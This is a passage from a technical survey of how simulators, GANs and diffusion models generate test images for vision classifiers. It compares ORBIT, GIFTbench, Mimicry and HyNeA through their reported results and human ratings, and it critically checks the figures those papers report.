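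The Mars results also support the explanation for the low scores without a GAN. The images made without a GAN seemed to expose the most serious errors, but training on them gave a slightly lower score than further training on the original photographs alone, so many of the errors were probably specific to the simulator.

Attaoui and colleagues conclude that testers should always combine a simulator with a GAN, but their results don't fully support this. Adding the GAN did not improve DeepJanus in either setting, possibly because DeepJanus tends to find distant cars, which the GAN then erases. A GAN trained on the same photographs as the model also can't add much that those photographs lack. If Cityscapes has no snow, Pix2PixHD is unlikely to generate any, so DESIGNATE mainly tests new arrangements of familiar-looking objects.

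### Testing when the simulator has no answers

Many simulators don't supply the answers a tester needs. PANGU, which the European Space Agency and many space companies use, renders detailed planetary surfaces but can't produce segmentation masks. Attaoui and Pastore (2025), in *GAN-enhanced Simulation-driven DNN Testing in Absence of Ground Truth*, therefore developed ORBIT, a version of DESIGNATE that replaces the IoU score with one of four scores that need no mask:

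- Flipping compares the model's answers for an image and its mirror image.
- Noise compares its answers before and after adding random noise.
- Surprise measures how far the model's internal response is from its responses to training images.
- Dropout switches off random neurons, runs the model five times and measures how much the answers vary.

For flipping, ORBIT mirrors the first output so that the two line up, then computes the mean IoU between them. Suppose the model marks 100 pixels as rock in the original image, but only 60 of them, and no others, in the mirrored one. The IoU for rock is 0.60, and at least one of the outputs must be wrong. Like other metamorphic relations, this one can't reveal an error that the model makes in both images, such as missing the same rock. The model also needs training on mirrored images, so Attaoui and Pastore first retrained a copy on a mixture of normal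 and mirrored ones.

They tested the scores on the Mars model. The first column of figures gives the median mean IoU on the generated images, where a lower value means the method is better at finding failures. The second gives the median on real photographs after retraining.

| Score guiding the search | Generated images | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Flipping | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Noise | 0.48 | 0.50 |
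| Surprise | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Dropout | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| Correct masks (DESIGNATE) | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Random positions | 0.64 | 0.49 |

Flipping produced slightly harder images than the search that used correct masks, while dropout did hardly better than chance. If the model's answers for an image and its mirror image disagree, at least one must be wrong, but an uncertain answer can still be correct.

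The benefit for retraining was small. With flipping, noise and surprise, the median was one point higher than with random positions. The difference was larger for the hardest photographs, with a 5th-percentile score of around 0.20, compared with 0.11 for random positions. But further training without any generated images had raised that score from 0.01 to 0.17.

The search in these tests didn't use the masks, but Pix2PixHD still needed them to make the images. Attaoui and Pastore then replaced it with CycleGAN, which translates the simulator's picture directly. Retraining worked about as well, with medians of 0.50 to 0.51. They couldn't compare the models' errors on the new images, because a rock in the simulator's picture might be missing after translation.

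ORBIT's images come without masks, so people have to label them before using them for retraining. In the first set of tests, each version produced between 649 and 865 images per run. A tester who only wants to understand the failures can group similar images and check about five from each group. Attaoui and Pastore suggest that the same scores could guide diffusion models, which can generate realistic landscapes but don't supply matching masks.

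## Test images from diffusion models in GIFTbench and HyNeA

When a diffusion model generates an image from a prompt such as "a photo of a pizza", the prompt supplies the expected label, so the tester needs neither a simulator nor a labelled photograph. The test generator still has to steer the image so that the model under test makes an error, while keeping the pizza recognisable as a pizza. GIFTbench uses a genetic search over the noise to do this, and HyNeA uses gradients.

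### One search with three kinds of generator

GIFTbench began as a benchmark that Maryam and colleagues presented at ICST, a software testing conference, in 2025. Earlier latent-space tools differed in both their generative model and their search algorithm, so nobody could tell which explained their results. Maryam and colleagues therefore ran the same genetic algorithm, described in the first section, with a VAE, a GAN and Stable Diffusion.

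The fitness is again the classifier's score for the right class minus its score for the highest-scoring other class. A picture of a pizza that scores 0.70 for "pizza" and 0.20 for "plate" has a fitness of 0.50. If an altered version scores 0.35 for "pizza" and 0.45 for "plate", its fitness is −0.10 and the search stops.

The step size sets the strength of the mutation noise. It doubles after each round that fails to improve the best fitness and returns to its starting value once the fitness improves. From a start of 0.01, three rounds without progress raise it to 0.08, and ten raise it to 10.24. Larger steps help the search leave a region where small changes have no effect. Clipping keeps even the largest steps within the range seen in training.

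Each search could run for up to 250 rounds of 25 images. Maryam and colleagues began with 100 images for each model and task, and dropped those the classifier already got wrong.

### Results from digits to photographs

The table shows how many true failures each model produced from its 100 starting images, with the larger of two initial step sizes. The counts come from the survey of 364 people described earlier.

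| Task | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 36 | 42 | 12 |
| House numbers | 8 | 15 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 5 | 37 |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 9 | 23 | 46 |
| ImageNet, pizza | 15 | 44 | 63 |

A simple VAE is enough for MNIST. It produced nearly as many true failures as the GAN and three times as many as the diffusion model. It also took only 6 minutes to train and 0.27 milliseconds to make an image, while the diffusion model took almost 7 hours to fine-tune and about a second per image. At these speeds, an average MNIST search would spend less than half a second generating images with the VAE and about 11 minutes with the diffusion model, even though the diffusion model needed fewer rounds. Stable Diffusion was trained on colour pictures, which may be why it adapted badly to small greyscale digits.

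With photographs, the classifier recognised only 14 of the VAE's 100 teddy bears and 25 of its 100 pizzas, so a tester would have to discard most of the starting images before the search. The diffusion model had 87 usable teddy bears and 73 usable pizzas. Most of the failures found from the VAE's few usable images were true ones.

On CIFAR-10, the diffusion model produced 37 true failures and the GAN produced 5. The paper's text gives this as 32 times as many, but 32 is the difference between the counts, and the ratio is about 7. Part of the gap may come from extra training rather than from diffusion itself. Stable Diffusion had already been trained on a huge general collection of captioned pictures before Maryam and colleagues fine-tuned it, while the VAE and GAN for CIFAR-10 were trained only on that dataset.

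Maryam and colleagues found no clear evidence that larger steps make images less valid or less likely to keep their label. This fits most of their results, but house numbers from the diffusion model are an exception. For these images, 15 of 66 failures were true with the smaller step but only 4 of 95 with the larger one, a drop too big to attribute to chance.

The lower guidance scale used during mutation may also have caused some of the diffusion model's images to stop matching their labels. The scale was 3.5 for the starting images but only 1.4 during mutation, and a lower value lets an image stray further from the prompt that supplies its label. Maryam and colleagues chose both values after preliminary experiments, but they don't report how many images still matched their labels at other settings.

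### Mimicry and the mixing of two images

GIFTbench's mutations are random, and the fitness score only determines which ones are kept. In August 2024, Abdellatif, Chen and colleagues proposed more directed changes in *Deep Learning System Boundary Testing through Latent Space Style Mixing*. Their tool, Mimicry, takes features from an image of the class that the classifier is most likely to confuse with the correct one.

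Mimicry uses StyleGAN, a GAN that controls each picture through a stack of style vectors. The first few vectors control coarse features such as shape, the middle ones finer structure, and the last ones mainly colour. Suppose the tool generates a 5 and the classifier gives "5" a score of 0.4 and "6" a score of 0.2. Mimicry then generates a 6 and copies one or more of its style vectors into the stack for the 5. In one example, swapping a single middle vector changed the classifier's output to "6". The tool never swaps the coarse vectors, because doing so would probably change the digit that people see. It also checks that the result stays similar to the original.

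Weissl, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024), in *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing*, describe a later version that blends the vectors instead of swapping them. For each layer, the new vector is:

w′ = κ · w₀ + (1 − κ) · w_g

Here w₀ comes from the original picture, w_g from the picture of the rival class, and κ is a weight between 0 and 1. If a number is 1.0 in the first vector and 3.0 in the second, a weight of 0.75 gives 1.5. An evolutionary algorithm looks for weights that leave the classifier undecided. With p₁ and p₂ for its scores for the two classes, the algorithm tries to minimise:

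|p₁ − p₂| / (p₁ + p₂)

For scores of 0.4 and 0.2, this value is 0.33, and for two equal scores it is 0. A second objective rewards weights that differ from those already found.

About 20 people per dataset then looked at ten images from each tool and selected every class they could recognise. These are the shares of answers that included the original class:

| Dataset | Mimicry | SINVAD | DeepJanus |
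|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 46% | 36% | 69% |
| House numbers | 24% | 13% | 33% |
| CIFAR-10 | 47% | 26% | not tested |
| ImageNet (ten classes) | 19% | 24% | not tested |

People should disagree about a picture on the border between a 5 and a 6, so low figures for Mimicry are partly by design. On MNIST, 42% of the answers matched the rival class, so people mostly saw one of the two intended digits. On ImageNet, people recognised one of the ten classes 71% of the time, but only 6% of the answers matched the rival class, so people must often have seen an animal that was neither the original nor the rival.

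The choice of classes may explain some of this, since the ten included three kinds of shark and two kinds of ray, which many people can't tell apart even in good photographs. SINVAD's ImageNet pictures were mostly blurred copies of real photographs, yet people named the original class only 24% of the time. Weissl and colleagues report no answers for unaltered images, so it's unclear how many labels Mimicry changed.

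### Gradients through a diffusion model

HyNeA, which *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* introduced in 2026, doesn't use a population of candidate images. It trains a new network for each test image, attached to a diffusion model that stays fixed:

1. The diffusion model draws a picture of, say, a pizza, and HyNeA checks that the classifier under test recognises it.
2. HyNeA copies parts of the diffusion model into an added network and feeds that network the classifier's prediction. The connections between the two start at zero, so the added network has no effect at first.
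3. HyNeA computes a loss from the finished picture and the classifier's scores.
4. It traces the gradient of this loss back through the classifier and all the denoising steps, and adjusts the weights of the added network.
5. The diffusion model draws the picture again with the adjusted network. The process repeats until the classifier gives a wrong answer or the budget runs out.

The design comes from ControlNet, a method for steering diffusion models with sketches, poses or similar signals. Each block of the combined model computes:

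output = F(z) + γ · G(z + c)

F is the original block, G is its trainable copy, z is the input to the block, c is the signal derived from the classifier's prediction, and γ is the strength of the connection. If F gives 2.0 and G gives 0.5, the output is 2.0 while γ is zero and 2.1 once γ reaches 0.2. ControlNet needs many examples that pair a control signal with a suitable picture, but HyNeA needs none because the classifier's behaviour determines whether a change was useful.

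The loss has two parts with equal weight:

loss = D(A, B) − ln p_t

D(A, B) is the overall pixel difference between the new picture and the original, and p_t is the classifier's score for a chosen wrong class. Raising that score from 0.05 to 0.60 lowers the second part of the loss from 3.0 to 0.5, so a change that does this reduces the total loss if it adds less than 2.5 to the pixel difference.

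A genetic search gets only one fitness value from each finished image, so it has to try many changes to find a good one. A gradient shows how to adjust every weight to reduce the loss. PGD, the adversarial attack described earlier, also uses gradients, but it changes each pixel separately. HyNeA can change pixels only by altering how the diffusion model generates the image, which should make meaningless noise less likely.

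With a very low learning rate (small steps), generating one test image could take up to 20 minutes, with almost no gain in quality. With a high rate, generation was fast but the images looked worse. The best range differed between tasks, so a tester has to find it again for each new kind of image.

### Fewer evaluations but similar running times

The 2026 study tested three ImageNet classifiers. An evaluation means that the classifier processes one image. These are averages per test image, and all the times are measured:

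| Classifier | HyNeA | Mimicry | GIFTbench |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-50 | 25 evaluations, 94 s | 2,498 evaluations, 109 s | 700 evaluations, 206 s |
| EfficientNetV2 | 25 evaluations, 98 s | 2,485 evaluations, 110 s | 282 evaluations, 190 s |
| ViT-L-16 | 17 evaluations, 64 s | 2,529 evaluations, 121 s | 318 evaluations, 213 s |

HyNeA needed about a hundredth of Mimicry's evaluations, but each one took nearly 4 seconds, against less than 0.05 for Mimicry. Most of that time goes into generating the image with a large diffusion model and backpropagating the gradient through it. HyNeA's times varied widely from image to image, with standard deviations of about 100 seconds on the first two classifiers. Its small lead over Mimicry on those two could be due to chance, but its lead on ViT-L-16 is more convincing.

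The paper also states that HyNeA needs roughly 28 times fewer evaluations than GIFTbench. This is true only of WideResNet-50. The ratio is about 11 for EfficientNetV2 and 19 for ViT-L-16.

On photographs of faces, Mimicry was faster than HyNeA, taking 52 seconds rather than 221, because its GAN was much smaller. But it changed the classifier's answer in only 1% of those tests. GIFTbench took 1,217 seconds and succeeded in 47% of the tests.

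The paper also estimates that a version of Mimicry using a diffusion model instead of a GAN would take about 1,149 seconds per ImageNet picture and 1,261 seconds per face. Nobody has built or run that version. Each estimate is Mimicry's number of evaluations multiplied by the time HyNeA's diffusion model needs for each picture. GIFTbench also runs a genetic search over a diffusion model, so its measured speed provides a rough check. At that speed, 2,500 evaluations on ImageNet would take between 12 and 28 minutes, a range that includes the estimate of 1,149 seconds (about 19 minutes). The case for gradients over genetic search is therefore plausible when both use a diffusion model, although the measured times alone don't establish it.

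In many applications, the number of evaluations matters less than these comparisons suggest, because classifying an image takes far less time than generating one. It matters more when each prediction is slow or costs money, as with a commercial service. HyNeA can't test such a service directly because it needs the classifier's gradients, while Mimicry and GIFTbench need only the scores.

### How people rated the pictures

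All of HyNeA's and GIFTbench's ImageNet pictures fooled the classifier, and so did 82 to 95% of Mimicry's. The study then asked people whether the original object was still there and how realistic each picture looked:

| Method | Label preserved | Realism (0 to 1) | "Unsure" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyNeA | 79% | 0.75 | 2.5% |
| GIFTbench | 46% | 0.44 | 7.5% |
| Mimicry | 29% | 0.39 | 7.5% |

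These figures are based on only 20 valid survey responses. Eleven people rated one batch of images and nine rated another. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.34, which researchers usually call fair. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

GIFTbench's 46% is the least reliable result because it comes from only four pictures. GIFTbench could generate only two of the ten classes, pizza and teddy bear, and each batch contained one picture of each. In the much larger study by Maryam and colleagues, 109 (68%) of the diffusion model's 160 misclassified pizzas and teddy bears were valid and kept their label. That study used another classifier and asked people to choose from a list of classes, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But 68% is much closer to HyNeA's 79%, and the real gap between the two methods may be small.

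Mimicry and HyNeA had 20 pictures each, and a difference of 50 percentage points is too large to be an accident of sampling. However, the study replaced Mimicry's original objectives with HyNeA's loss, so Mimicry had to reach a particular wrong class instead of a tie between two classes. It also allowed at most 2,700 evaluations, while Weissl and colleagues had allowed 15,000. These changes probably aren't the main reason for the poor result, because in the earlier study, too, people recognised the original class in few of Mimicry's ImageNet pictures.

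The choice of generator may explain more. HyNeA used REPA-E, a recent diffusion model, while GIFTbench used the older Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Mimicry used a GAN. Some of Mimicry's pictures may have looked wrong before the search began, but people didn't rate the starting pictures. LPIPS, the learned measure of visual difference used in the 2025 comparison of four generators, partly avoids this problem because it compares each result with its own starting picture. HyNeA's changes averaged about 0.3 on this measure and Mimicry's about 0.73, which supports the view that HyNeA alters pictures less. Finding out whether gradients are the reason would require running a genetic search and HyNeA on the same diffusion model and showing people both sets of results.

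A small change that people barely notice can also be a sign of an ordinary adversarial attack. HyNeA follows the classifier's gradient, as PGD does, and the added network might learn to produce faint patterns that mislead only that classifier. Testing the finished images on a second classifier would help show whether this happens, but the paper reports no such test.

### Faces and street scenes

HyNeA also fooled the model in every test on two other tasks: recognizing face attributes such as "eyeglasses" or "smiling", and detecting cars and other objects in street scenes with YOLOv8. Nobody checked the labels for either task.

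These success rates are hard to interpret because HyNeA can make a classifier stop reporting eyeglasses by removing the glasses from the face, and the classifier's new answer is then correct. The paper presents it as a strength that the method can change a face until "the attribute appears or disappears", using the classifier under test to decide when this has happened. A tester needs an independent check of whether the glasses are still there. In a street scene, the method could similarly hide a car from the detector by painting it out. The pixel-difference term discourages large edits, but it may not prevent these removals, because a pair of glasses or a distant car covers few pixels.

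The ImageNet survey can't replace the missing checks, because a pizza fills much of the picture and removing it would change the image far more than removing a pair of glasses would.

### Simple edits and edited captions

In August 2026, *Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems* compared diffusion and GAN edits with much simpler edits, such as changes in brightness. It applied techniques from ten categories to three sets of images and tested two models that search for similar pictures. The number of failures made up 40% of each technique's overall score, realism another 40%, and the steadiness of the results 20%.

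Diffusion came first with 0.684. Photometric changes, which include brightness, contrast and simulated weather, scored 0.682, and GANs came fifth with 0.655. The study tried each technique at only one strength and didn't test whether the differences between scores were significant, so the order of the top two means very little. For this task, a tester with a small budget could start with the simpler photometric changes.

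The realism scores came from LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. On 900 images that people also rated, its scores differed from theirs by an average of 1.15 points out of 18. But rewording the question shifted its scores by 2.8 points, more than enough to reorder techniques with similar scores. The study also assumed that every edit kept the picture's category. On CIFAR-10, simulated weather changed the images so much that the researchers doubt this assumption holds, and they treat the failure counts for such strong edits as upper limits.

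*Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone*, from November 2026, searches over captions rather than the noise. A language model adds one detail to "a photo of a dragonfly", such as a pond in the background. A second language model filters out implausible captions, a diffusion model generates images from the remaining ones, and an object detector rejects images without a dragonfly. The method keeps the image on which a stand-in classifier, ResNet-50, has the highest loss, then adds another detail to its caption. Four ImageNet classifiers averaged 77% accuracy after one round, 50% after two and 24% after three.

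The images were hard for several kinds of classifier, although only ResNet-50 had guided the search. A tester without access to a system's gradients or scores could therefore search with a stand-in model and try the resulting images on the real system. Images generated from the plain captions lowered accuracy by no more than 1%, so the errors must come from the added details rather than the images' artificial look.

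Some of those errors come from the test images and their labels rather than from the classifier. In the human check described in the first section, 16% of the pictures that the detector accepted didn't contain the expected object. The share in the final test set is probably higher, because the search favours pictures with a high loss, and a picture of a pond without a dragonfly is likely to have one. Adding another object to the scene lowered accuracy more than changing the background or the object's appearance. One of the most effective additions was a hot-air balloon, and "balloon" is an ImageNet class. If a classifier answers "balloon" for a picture of a dragonfly next to a balloon, the answer counts as wrong even though the picture contains a balloon.
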